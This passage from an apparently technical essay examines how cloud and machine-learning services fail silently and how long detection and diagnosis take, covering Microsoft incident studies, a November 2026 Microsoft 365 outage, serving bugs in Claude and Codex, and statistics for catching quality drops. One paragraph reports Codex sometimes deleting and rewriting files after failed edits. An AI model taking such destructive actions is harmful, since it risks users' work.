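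During a large incident, the detector's flags are more reliable, but acting on all of them is riskier. If 1,000 of the 10,000 servers are failing, the same detector flags 950 of them and 90 healthy ones, so 91 percent of its flags are correct. Removing all 1,040 flagged servers at once would take away about a tenth of the fleet and could overload the rest.

Operators therefore limit what the software can do by itself. Guo and colleagues let Pingmesh's software restart at most 20 switches a day. Such a limit caps the damage from mistakes but doesn't help the software choose the right machines. If software picked 20 of the 109 flagged servers at random, fewer than two would be failing on average. Pingmesh instead scores each switch by the share of its servers that have the symptom, and restarts only switches with high scores.

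AWS advises customers who automatically terminate outlier servers to limit how many they terminate in a short time, or to alert a person instead. Its load balancers reduce traffic to suspect servers without removing them, and do so for at most half of the servers. A wrongly suspected server gradually regains its traffic once its error rate looks normal. Wrongly reducing a server's traffic is much less disruptive than needlessly replacing the server or copying all of its data elsewhere.

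### Whose failure is it?

A request timeout shows that something failed, but the cause could be the component being called, the network or the caller itself. Guo and colleagues found that about half of the "network" problems reported at Microsoft were not caused by the network. Before Pingmesh, the network team had to investigate each complaint by hand to show that the network was not at fault, while the engineers who owned the broken service waited for the wrong team.

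Pingmesh gave the network team and its customers the same measurements. The team first used the charts to show customers that the network was fine, and customers later used them to show that it wasn't. Guo and colleagues go further and say that an incident isn't the network's fault if Pingmesh's data shows no network problem. The slow long-distance transfers suggest more caution, since normal results from one-packet probes can't rule out every communication problem.

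In Huang and colleagues' tests of Panorama, an overloaded ZooKeeper follower repeatedly reported that the leader was unhealthy, but the other callers outvoted it. When many followers were overloaded, Panorama wrongly declared the leader unhealthy. Majority voting assumes that most callers are healthy, but overload often affects many at once.

Some calls also involve several components. When HDFS writes data, it sets up a chain of machines, and if that fails, any of them may be responsible. HDFS records which machine caused the error, and Panorama can use that record. Chains of services are harder to diagnose. If service A calls B while B is waiting for C, A will report B as unhealthy, and Panorama doesn't trace the cause back to C. In one of the 22 failures that Lou and colleagues reproduced, the client detector identified the wrong process, which would have misled engineers.

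Combining evidence from many callers can help locate a fault. Suppose virtual machines in two clusters use disks in two storage clusters. If machines in only one cluster lose access to disks in both storage clusters, the fault is probably in the machines' cluster or its network. If machines in both clusters lose access only to disks in one storage cluster, the fault is more likely in that storage cluster. *Deepview* describes a system at Azure that locates virtual-disk failures by combining evidence in this way, because methods that examined one component at a time had proved inadequate.

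### Why a gap remains

Better detectors can shorten the time during which users and monitors disagree, but they can't eliminate the disagreement. Borrill argues that failure detection can't solve the problem, because parts of a system have different information, and timeouts and retries can't synchronize that information within a fixed time. This is correct for a network with no limit on message delay, but it is little help in estimating how long the disagreement has to last in practice. Panorama usually passed a report to another machine in less than a millisecond. The delay matters more when the network is broken, because a caller's report may be lost along with its request.

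Thresholds can miss failures even when every report arrives. A loss rate of 1 in 2,000 is at least five times the normal rate in Guo and colleagues' data centers, but it is too low to trigger Pingmesh's alarm. Lowering the threshold would catch it but also raise more false alarms. Users also have different needs, so a threshold that suits most of them will be too high for some.

Users' reports also miss wrong answers that the users accept. People can catch some errors that programs accept, and *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an attempt to automate a human reader's check of an AI agent's output.

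AWS accepts that some failures will always escape a service's own monitoring, and tells customers to build detection and recovery into their applications. It also notes that many customers would rather wait for the service to recover, and accept a longer outage, than build and run more monitoring.

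## How long outages take to detect and diagnose

The length of an outage depends on how long engineers take to notice it, find its cause and restore service:

outage length ≈ time to detect + time to diagnose + time to mitigate

O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* defines time to detect as the time from the start of the impact until an operator can see the incident. Triage, the choice of a team to handle the incident, comes before diagnosis. At Microsoft, triage can take several rounds, according to *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024). Mitigation restores service, often through a temporary measure such as going back to an older version of the software. A permanent repair may come later.

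The sum is only approximate, because engineers often start mitigating before they know the cause. The share of time each phase takes also varies. AWS engineers traced their DNS fault of October 2025 within 50 minutes, but the outage lasted more than 14 hours. Finding the cause can take weeks or months when the fault is slow hardware.

### Public reports of 597 outages

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, studied outages at 32 popular internet services. For each service and each month from 2009 through 2015, they ran a web search and read the first 30 results. They found 1,247 news stories and postmortems about 597 unplanned outages.

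Reports gave the duration of 69 percent of the outages. The median duration ranged from 1.5 to 24 hours depending on the cause, and almost every type of cause produced at least one outage longer than 50 hours. Of the 32 services, 25 averaged more than 8.8 hours of downtime a year, so they missed 99.9 percent availability. These are minimum figures, since the press doesn't cover every outage.

Public reports are much less useful for studying diagnosis, because they gave no cause for 355 of the 597 outages. Upgrades contributed to 54 of the other 242, network failures to 52 and software bugs to 51. Some outages had more than one cause.

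Gunawi and colleagues studied why services with so many redundant components still went down. They found outages in which the system hadn't detected the failure, hadn't switched over correctly or had backups that failed too. One service monitored surges in reads and writes but not in authentication requests, so it didn't detect the surge of authentication requests that overloaded it.

### Who notices first

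Companies' internal records show more about detection. Four studies of such records all come from Microsoft:

- *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), by Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, examined 152 severe incidents at the chat and meeting service Teams. Satarin (2023) summarizes the results in a talk of the same name.
- Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, counted who reported incidents at 306 services in 2022, and then studied why monitors had missed some of them.
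- Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, compared incidents at generative AI services with an equal number from other services, from June 2020 to February 2024.
- Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analyzed all 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in a system that runs language models for customers.

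| Study | Incidents | Monitors noticed first | People noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganatra and colleagues | 306 services | 96.7% | At most 3.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Services without generative AI | 86.3% | 13.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Generative AI services | 61.7% | 38.3% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Severe incidents in language-model serving | 74% | 26% |

"People" includes engineers as well as customers, and some of Microsoft's "customers" are other teams within the company. The last column is therefore an upper limit on how often outside customers noticed first.

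The Teams study instead measured how often monitoring worked. It worked as it should in 52 percent of the incidents and failed for a known reason in about 36 percent. The postmortems for the other 12 percent were unclear on this point.

The 96.7 percent figure probably makes monitoring look better than it is. It covers incidents of all but the lowest severity, and at some services monitors keep opening low-priority tickets that nobody investigates. Each ticket counts as an incident that a monitor detected first. Suppose a company has 100 serious incidents, and its monitors catch 70 of them and also open 900 minor tickets. The monitors have then detected 97 percent of all incidents but only 70 percent of the serious ones. The lower figures for severe incidents fit this explanation.

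New services may also have weaker monitoring. Chen and colleagues found that 45.9 percent of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from ones built for other kinds of service. The monitors missed more incidents and raised more false alarms, 11 percent compared with 3.8 percent for other services. Because both errors were more common, these services probably needed better signals and not just different thresholds.

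The rise from 61.7 percent to 74 percent between the two AI studies doesn't show that monitoring improved. The earlier figure covers many services and all severity levels, while the later one covers severe incidents in a single system.

### What a missed alarm costs

At the services that Ganatra and colleagues studied, incidents that customers reported took on average about 10.7 times as long to detect as those that monitors reported, and incidents that engineers reported took about 10 times as long. Customer-reported incidents also took about 3.75 times as long to mitigate.

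A small share of missed incidents can therefore account for much of the time that failures go unnoticed. If 3.3 percent of incidents take 10 times as long to detect as the rest, their share of the total detection time is

(0.033 × 10) / (0.033 × 10 + 0.967 × 1) ≈ 25%

These ratios don't show how much time a better monitor would have saved. Failures that monitors miss may also be harder to understand, in which case they would take longer to fix even with an early alarm.

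### Why monitors missed

To find out what had gone wrong, Ganatra and colleagues studied the repairs teams made to their monitoring after severe incidents. They collected 973 repairs and sorted 200 by hand. The language model GPT-3.5 sorted the rest. It was 73 percent accurate in a test, so the researchers checked 400 of its labels themselves. This left 579 usable repairs.

| What was wrong | Share of repairs |
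|---|---|
| No monitor for the problem | 40% |
| Missing or unsuitable data | 18% |
| Faulty alarm rule | 13% |
| Monitor covered too little | 10% |
| Bug in the monitor's setup | 6% |
| Poor documentation and other problems | 6% |
| Not a monitoring problem | 6% |

Only about 2 percent of these repairs changed a threshold, though thresholds get a lot of attention in research on failure detection. Usually, nobody had set up a monitor. Of the monitors that teams added, 45 percent checked behavior specific to one service, which a standard health check wouldn't cover. Another 29 percent were basic health checks of things like availability and latency.

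The Teams study supports this. In about half of the incidents where monitoring had failed for a known reason, either the monitor or the data it needed was missing. It also found that code bugs and failures in other services took the longest to detect. Some of its more detailed results rest on very few cases. For example, 42 percent of the incidents that monitoring couldn't detect involved another service's failure, but that is only three of seven incidents.

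Faulty alarm rules were less common than missing monitors in Ganatra and colleagues' study, but incidents with faulty rules more often became outages (41 percent, compared with 26 percent of those with no monitor). One possible reason is that a team with a monitor assumes the problem is covered.

Engineers sometimes fail to act on an alarm. In many of the outages, a monitor had first raised a less severe alert, but the engineer on call didn't resolve the problem because the alert came with no instructions or explanation. *Failures and Fixes* (2020) describes an incident in which unrelated errors from other systems obscured the important one, and another in which engineers dismissed a warning as a temporary problem.

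Teams also repeat each other's monitoring omissions. One Microsoft service lost its connection to a database and had no monitor for failed connections, so its team added one. Later, a second service that shared more than 40 percent of the first one's dependencies had database timeouts. Its monitors missed them too, and a person found the problem.

### From alarm to recovery

An automatic alarm can speed up the later phases because it often identifies the failing service and links to a troubleshooting guide. In Chen and colleagues' study, 9.3 percent of AI incidents reported by monitors had to move to another team, compared with 14.3 percent of those reported by people.

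AI incidents also took about 72 percent longer to mitigate than others. Chen and colleagues give times only in unnamed units, so the number of hours is unknown. They attribute the difference partly to how hard AI incidents are to diagnose, since one symptom can have several causes.

But finding the cause is often not the slowest part. In the Teams study, complex causes delayed mitigation in only 7 percent of incidents. In 30 percent, poor documentation, slow procedures or manual steps in deploying a fix delayed mitigation after engineers had identified the cause. Engineers resolved nearly 80 percent of the incidents without changing code or configuration by hand, most often by rolling back to an earlier version.

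Ranganathan and colleagues measured time to mitigate from the start of the incident, so it includes detection and diagnosis. A quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate in April 2025 and more than about 49 hours in May. The researchers attribute the increase to manual repairs. But in 48 percent of the 156 incidents, engineers only watched the system, so the time to mitigate reflects how long the fault lasted rather than how fast they worked.

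Customers can find an outage even harder to diagnose than the provider does. In February 2026, a cleanup job at Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block of internet addresses that customers had brought to Cloudflare's network. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, before engineers stopped it. The monitoring company ThousandEyes found that the outage was especially hard to diagnose because affected customers might not have recognized Cloudflare as the source (cited in Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*).

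### Microsoft's outage of November 12, 2026

On November 12, 2026, a software defect made email and many other Microsoft 365 services unavailable to customers around the world for almost a day. The defect was in the network gateway servers of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft installs an update that contains the defect |
| November 11 | Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's server capacity goes out of service |
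| November 12, 16:20 | Customers begin to lose access |
| Within two hours | More than 80 percent of the servers stop responding at the worst point |
| November 13, 16:10 | The impact on customers ends |
| November 14, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |
| November 15 | Microsoft issues a preliminary report |
| November 20 | Microsoft issues its final report |

The exact times are from *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report by the consultancy 365Fanatic. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes the preliminary report.

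The defect caused lock contention, in which many threads wait for the same lock. This used up a server's processor time and memory until the server stopped responding. Contention was worse on newer servers with more processor cores, but Microsoft had focused its load tests on older, weaker hardware. The update passed those tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) names three conditions that exposed the defect. Maintenance had reduced the gateway's capacity, Teams traffic had shifted onto the same gateway, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and writes that it would not have caused a disruption without the defect.

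As with Azure's storage nodes, the system correctly detected that a server had failed, but its automatic response then made the others more likely to fail. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to working servers with the same defect, and the extra load made them fail too. With 14 percent of capacity missing, each remaining server had to carry about 16 percent more load than usual. With 80 percent of the servers down, the same traffic would have put five times the normal load on each of the others.

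Detection was probably a small part of the delay, because a failure this large is hard to overlook. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) says that customers worldwide began reporting problems the same day. If the engineers' fix for the defect ended the outage, they must have completed the diagnosis within the 23 hours and 50 minutes of impact.

Waiting traffic hindered recovery by overwhelming servers again as soon as they came back, much as in a metastable failure, and Microsoft's automated recovery wasn't designed for such a broad failure. Engineers also couldn't quickly roll back the change because it was several months old, so they had to write a new update that restored the earlier behavior.

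Time to detect is measured from when users are first affected, so it excludes the three months before the outage. During those months the defect was a latent fault, and even a perfect monitor of users' experience would have found nothing. A load test on the newer servers might have exposed the defect.

### Do AI tools shorten the delays?

Microsoft engineers already use language models to help with incidents. In the 2025 study of language-model serving, Ranganathan and colleagues report that two such tools, ICM Analyzer and DRI Copilot, improved triage and reduced manual work, although most incidents still needed human decisions. They don't compare times with and without the tools, so we can't tell from the study whether the tools shortened outages. The mix of incidents also changed from month to month, so the longer mitigation times in May aren't evidence against the tools.

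In an earlier test at Microsoft, described in *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023), Ahmed and colleagues measured the quality of suggestions from GPT-3-type models by comparing the causes they suggested with those engineers had recorded. In one case, the engineers had written that a customer was sending very large amounts of data, and the model suggested that data above a size limit had crashed part of the system. Some engineers doubted that the models would help with unusual incidents, which are frequent at Microsoft. Today's models are far more capable, so those doubts may no longer apply. But a suggestion that matches the recorded cause may save no time if it arrives after the engineers have found the cause themselves.

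The share of an outage that a diagnosis tool can save depends on how long the other phases take. Suppose an outage takes one hour to detect, two to diagnose and three to mitigate. A tool that halves diagnosis time shortens the outage from six hours to five, or by 17 percent. The results from Teams suggest that automating the steps after diagnosis could save as much time or more. In Microsoft's November outage, even after a quick diagnosis, engineers would still have had to write an update and bring back servers under heavy load.

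A convincing test would assign the tool to some incidents at random and measure the time from first harm to recovery. It would also count the time engineers lose to wrong suggestions.

### What incident records leave out

Nobody writes a postmortem for an unnoticed failure, so average detection times are especially unreliable for gray failures. Suppose a service has ten failures, and monitors catch nine in five minutes each. The average time to detect is five minutes while the tenth goes unnoticed, but it rises to about nine days if somebody discovers that failure after 90 days.

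Researchers then exclude more records. Ghosh and colleagues left out about 35 percent of incidents because their postmortems were incomplete. Ganatra and colleagues included only completed repairs, so their results omit monitoring gaps that teams found but never fixed. *Failures and Fixes* notes that incident reports don't always state whether a person or a monitor detected the problem.

Companies also write their own accounts of outages, and outsiders can seldom check them. All four internal studies are by researchers who worked at Microsoft, at least as interns. Chen and colleagues withheld the number of incidents because of company policy, and Ranganathan and colleagues couldn't release their raw data. Even an honest account can change quickly. Microsoft's preliminary report on the November outage attributed the missing server capacity to an "unrelated issue" from the day before. The final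 report, five days later, attributed it to planned maintenance, which may be the same event but suggests a different lesson.

Naming a single root cause often requires a choice. Ranganathan and colleagues chose whichever cause came first in the incident summary, while Chen and colleagues chose the most prominent one. In both studies, people who independently labeled the same incidents agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied the rule consistently. *Incidents*, a practitioner's review of critical incidents, avoids the term "root cause" and classifies incidents by trigger, because most of them have several causes. Gunawi and colleagues allowed several labels per outage and gave four to a 2014 Azure outage, in which an operator mistakenly applied a configuration change too widely during an upgrade and exposed a bug.

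A count of root causes that takes the first cause mentioned would record Microsoft's November outage as a software bug, because the company's summary begins with the defect. The defect had been harmless for three months until the three conditions occurred, though by Microsoft's account those conditions would have done no harm without it. The count would leave out the automatic rerouting, even though the failure could not have spread as it did if the system had limited how much traffic it moved to the remaining servers.

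## Machine learning services that run normally and answer worse

In Microsoft's November outage, the servers stopped responding, so customers and monitors soon agreed that something was wrong. But a machine learning service can give worse answers while every server responds on time. Chen and colleagues describe a monitor on Microsoft's generative AI services that opens a serious incident if more than 4 percent of calls fail within an hour. A call that returns a bad answer counts as a success. Of the severe incidents they studied, 14.5 percent involved invalid answers, and the reports often came from users.

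### Why a model seldom raises an error

An ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote, and it can stop with an error when an input fits none of them. A learned model is a formula whose numbers come from training on examples, and the formula gives a result for almost any input. Consider a small model that estimates the probability p that a card payment is fraudulent:

z = −4 + 0.01a + 2n

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

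Here a is the amount in dollars, and n is 1 if the customer's account is new and 0 if it isn't. For a $300 payment from a new account, z is 1 and p is 73 percent. If a mistake elsewhere puts the customer's postal code in place of the amount, p is still between 0 and 1.

For each token it writes, a large language model calculates a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then picks a token. Wrong scores also produce valid probabilities, so the software usually raises an error only for something like an input of the wrong size.

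*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that made Google's Gemma 3 model miscalculate the total for a food order. On Hugging Face's standard software, the model added $15, $3 and $2, included the delivery fee and tip, and gave the correct total of $29. On vLLM, a program that serves models faster, it listed the same three prices but added them as 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100. The same bug cut the model's accuracy on one benchmark by nearly 30 percent without triggering any warnings. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found a mistake in how vLLM limited the stretch of text that parts of the model could use.

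Engineers wrote about such failures before chatbots became popular. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues at Google described feedback loops and unstable data sources as hidden maintenance problems in machine learning. In 2019, Breck and colleagues, also at Google, presented a system that checks data before a model uses it.

### How the answers get worse

Sometimes the world changes and the model doesn't. If x stands for the inputs and y for the right answer, the data a model meets follow

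P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

and either factor can change. In data drift, P(x) changes. For example, holiday shopping brings larger payments than the fraud model saw in training. In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. If thieves start opening accounts and waiting a month before they use them, a payment from an established account looks the same as before but is more likely to be fraudulent.

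A mismatch between training and serving can do similar damage on the first day. Companies often prepare training data with one program and live data with another. Suppose the training program treats an account as new for 30 days and the live program for only 7. For a 10-day-old account, n is 1 in training and 0 in service, so the model's estimate for the $300 payment drops from 73 percent to 27 percent. The model still does well in every test that uses the training program's data. Language models have an equivalent problem when engineers convert them to run on faster software. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) counts eight bugs in which conversion tools silently wrote model files that looked complete but were wrong.

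Broken data feeds often start with an error that some program then hides. The fraud model might get account ages from another service and be programmed to use n = 0 if that service doesn't respond. When the service fails, the model treats every account as established, and the $300 payment again scores 27 percent. If the program recorded "missing" as a separate value, a monitor could count the missing values.

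Even when the input is right, a service can give a wrong answer because the processor is defective, the software rounds too coarsely, or a compiler (the program that turns code into machine instructions) translates the code badly. Gu and colleagues studied 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. They attributed about 31 percent to the serving software's general logic, 26 percent to the code that defines each model, 25 percent to specialized calculation routines and 19 percent to numerical precision alone. They found these errors by searching bug reports for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage", so the sample contains only errors that somebody noticed.

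A model's decisions can also bias the data used to retrain it. If the fraud model blocks a payment, nobody learns whether the payment was honest. When engineers retrain the model on completed payments, its false alarms are missing from the data, so the new model can't learn from them. Letting a small random share of suspicious payments through would supply the missing examples, but it would also allow some fraud.

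In language-model agents, this feedback can happen within one conversation. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a conversation that has nearly filled the model's working memory. The model writes a summary, and the conversation restarts from it. After several rounds, the model could be working from a summary of a summary, and OpenAI's tests confirmed that its performance fell with each round. A growing share of sessions used these summaries, so average quality could fall even if nobody changed the model.

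### What monitors can measure without the right answers

A customer may not dispute a fraudulent payment for weeks, and for many chatbot questions nobody ever records the right answer. Until operators learn the right answer, if they ever do, they have to rely on indirect signals.

| Signal | Can reveal | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Response times and error counts | Crashes and overload | Wrong answers that arrive on time |
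| Inputs, such as the share of missing values | A failed data feed | Faults in a few requests, and concept drift |
| Outputs, such as the share of payments blocked | Garbled text or a sudden change in decisions | Plausible wrong answers |
| Agreement with a reference version | Serving and numerical faults | Mistakes that both versions make |
| Test questions with known answers | A broad loss of ability | Faults that the test's questions or servers don't touch |
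| User feedback | Harm that users notice | Wrong answers that users accept |

If 5 percent of payments normally come from new accounts and the account service fails completely, that share drops to zero, which is easy to spot. If only one lookup in 50 fails, the share drops to 4.9 percent, and normal daily variation can be larger than that. Pure concept drift, in which the correct answers change but the distribution of inputs doesn't, is even harder to detect. The model's outputs depend only on its inputs, so their distribution stays the same too, and no monitor of either will find a difference.

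Comparing a model with a reference version is more powerful, but rounding makes the two differ slightly even when both are correct. EKKA, the diagnostic tool that Gu and colleagues built, therefore measures each component's error relative to normal rounding error:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

X_T is the component's output in the suspect software, X_R is the reference's output at the same low precision, and Y_R is the reference's output at full precision. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If rounding shifts the reference's output by 0.02 and the suspect's output is off by 0.03, R is an unremarkable 1.5. If the suspect's output is off by 0.4 instead, R is 20. EKKA checks the components in the order they run to find the earliest one where R rises and stays high.

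On a benchmark of real errors, EKKA's first diagnosis was right 80 percent of the time, at an average cost of about $30 per case. It also traced four new errors, which the developers confirmed. However, it covers only the model's own code and the calculation routines, where about half of the studied errors began. Somebody also has to notice that answers are getting worse before EKKA can diagnose the cause.

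### How many graded answers it takes

Suppose a service normally gets 90 percent of its answers right, and operators grade a random sample from before a change and another from after it. They want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Each sample then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

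answers. For a fall from 90 to 89 percent, that is 7.84 × 0.1879 / 0.0001, or about 14,700 in each group.

If a fault lowers accuracy by ten points but reaches only 1 percent of traffic, the average falls by 0.1 point, from 90 to 89.9 percent. The number of answers needed to detect a drop grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting this one takes about 1.4 million answers in each group. If the operators grade the affected 1 percent separately, they need only about 200 answers in each group to detect the fall from 90 to 80 percent.

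Operators seldom know in advance which 1 percent of traffic to examine. They could divide traffic into 100 equal slices, for instance by hardware and software version, and test each one. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm per slice, about five healthy slices would trigger one. Keeping the total risk near 5 percent raises the requirement to about 470 answers per slice, or 47,000 in each group. That is about a thirtieth of the 1.4 million, but the method works only if one of the slices matches the traffic that the fault affects.

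Asking the same questions before and after the change also helps. If the fault turns 2 percent of answers from right to wrong and 1 percent from wrong to right, about 2,350 questions are enough to detect the one-point fall in accuracy. However, language models often pick tokens at random, so their answers vary between runs even without a fault, and more questions are needed.

Outsiders who test commercial models usually have far fewer test cases. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that gives a coding agent 50 programming tasks a day. A day's pass rate has to move by about 13.8 percentage points to count as a significant change. With 350 tasks the threshold is 4.8 points, and with 1,400 it is 2.3. A real drop equal to the threshold would go undetected about half the time.

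### Three bugs in Claude, August to September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began reporting worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company began investigating in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three unrelated bugs.

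| Bug | Models affected | Main period | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 | Worse answers |
| Wrong configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| Compiler fault in choosing the next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | August 26 to September 4 (September 12 for Opus 3) | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out |

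The first bug sent 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 sent many more requests there, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. After the wrong type of server handled a request, follow-up messages usually went to the same server. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period got at least one answer from the wrong type of server, while others noticed nothing. Among Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's cloud, the misrouted share peaked at only 0.18 percent.

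Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misdirected answers were. If accuracy on them fell from 90 to 80 percent, detecting the bug in the overall average would have taken about 2.2 million graded answers per group in early August and about 5,900 at the bug's peak. A test that never passes through the faulty routing would miss the bug at any sample size. Similarly, the heartbeats of Azure's unreachable virtual machine didn't reveal its broken network connection because they never crossed it.

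The compiler fault had a longer history. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and it added a workaround. The token was dropped because some steps used 16-bit numbers while others used 32-bit ones. In the 16-bit format, probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4010 both become about 0.4004, so one step can treat two tokens as tied while another ranks one higher, and the steps can disagree about which is most probable. In August 2025, engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also masked a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes and model settings.

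Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next. Engineers never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too as a precaution.

Before a release, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, engineers' spot checks and a trial with a small group of users. These didn't show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also writes that it depended too much on noisy evaluations. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

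Two other things slowed the diagnosis. Claude runs on three kinds of chips, and each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce. The company's public updates show that it came to understand the problem gradually. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's log of the incident, lists two resolved issues on September 9 and adds three days later that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

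Anthropic corrected the routing, added a test for unexpected characters, and switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also promised evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, continuous quality tests on production systems, and faster tools for tracing users' reports.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. Hearn objected that Anthropic's remedy was mainly to rely more on evaluations. His criticism is strong for the compiler fault, because finding the largest numbers in a list has an exact right answer. A test can compare the fast method with a slow, reliable one without statistics, though it would have had to include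 the batch sizes that triggered the fault. Unit tests of token selection would not have caught the routing bug, for which evaluations on production systems are a better remedy.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March to April 2026

Six months later, users made similar complaints about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the product around the models. These changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. This time the models and the programming interface through which other companies use them were unchanged.

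On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default setting for how long Claude reasons before answering from high to medium, because at high Claude sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change within the program, but users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and on April 7 the company restored high effort. Anthropic had known about the loss from its tests but misjudged how much users would mind it. The case resembles Mogul's intrinsic gray failures, in which the difficulty is deciding what counts as healthy.

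The second change, on March 26, was meant to save time and money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. After such a break, the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once and then resume keeping everything. Instead, a bug made it delete all but the latest block at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was working on a task, even the reasoning for that task disappeared. Claude kept working, but it became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

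This bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so short tests never triggered it. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and one of them hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic released a fix on April 10. The constant deletions also kept Claude Code from reusing stored copies of earlier input, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Tracking that reuse might have helped, because a drop in reuse is much easier to measure than a drop in the quality of reasoning.

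On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on April 20. Marginlab's thresholds suggest that a drop of about three points would be indistinguishable from noise in 350 test cases but might be detectable in 1,400.

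Anthropic had started investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. The three changes reached different users at different times, so they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The first two overlapped for two weeks. From April 10 to April 16, the current version of the program contained none of the three, and then the third arrived with a new model.

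Anthropic also lost some of its users' trust because of the delay. Fortune (2026) reports that several users canceled their subscriptions, some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

After the incident, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It will also release changes that might reduce intelligence gradually, after a longer trial period. When engineers gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code from March and the related code it needed, it found the bug that Opus 4.6 had missed. Anthropic is therefore giving its automated reviewer access to more of the company's code.

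### Complaints without one large cause

Users' complaints were right in both incidents, but complaints don't always lead to a clear fault. OpenAI investigated Codex in October 2025 after complaints grew around the September 15 launch of a new model. As at Anthropic, the company's own use and its main product measures showed no problem. Tibo reports that a week of full-time work found no large fault that would explain a steady decline.

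OpenAI did find several small problems with Codex. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI removed it. A bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. When an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted and rewrote the file, which could cause trouble if something interrupted the process. Users had also connected more outside tools to Codex over time, and OpenAI's evaluations favored simpler setups, so some of the perceived decline may have come from changes in how people used the product.

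To find these faults, OpenAI moved all its employees onto the setup that customers used and removed more than 60 internal feature switches. It also improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer. They were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. Operators can use complaints labeled this way to choose which traffic to grade separately, such as requests handled by one type of chip.

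## AI agents that turn errors into plausible output

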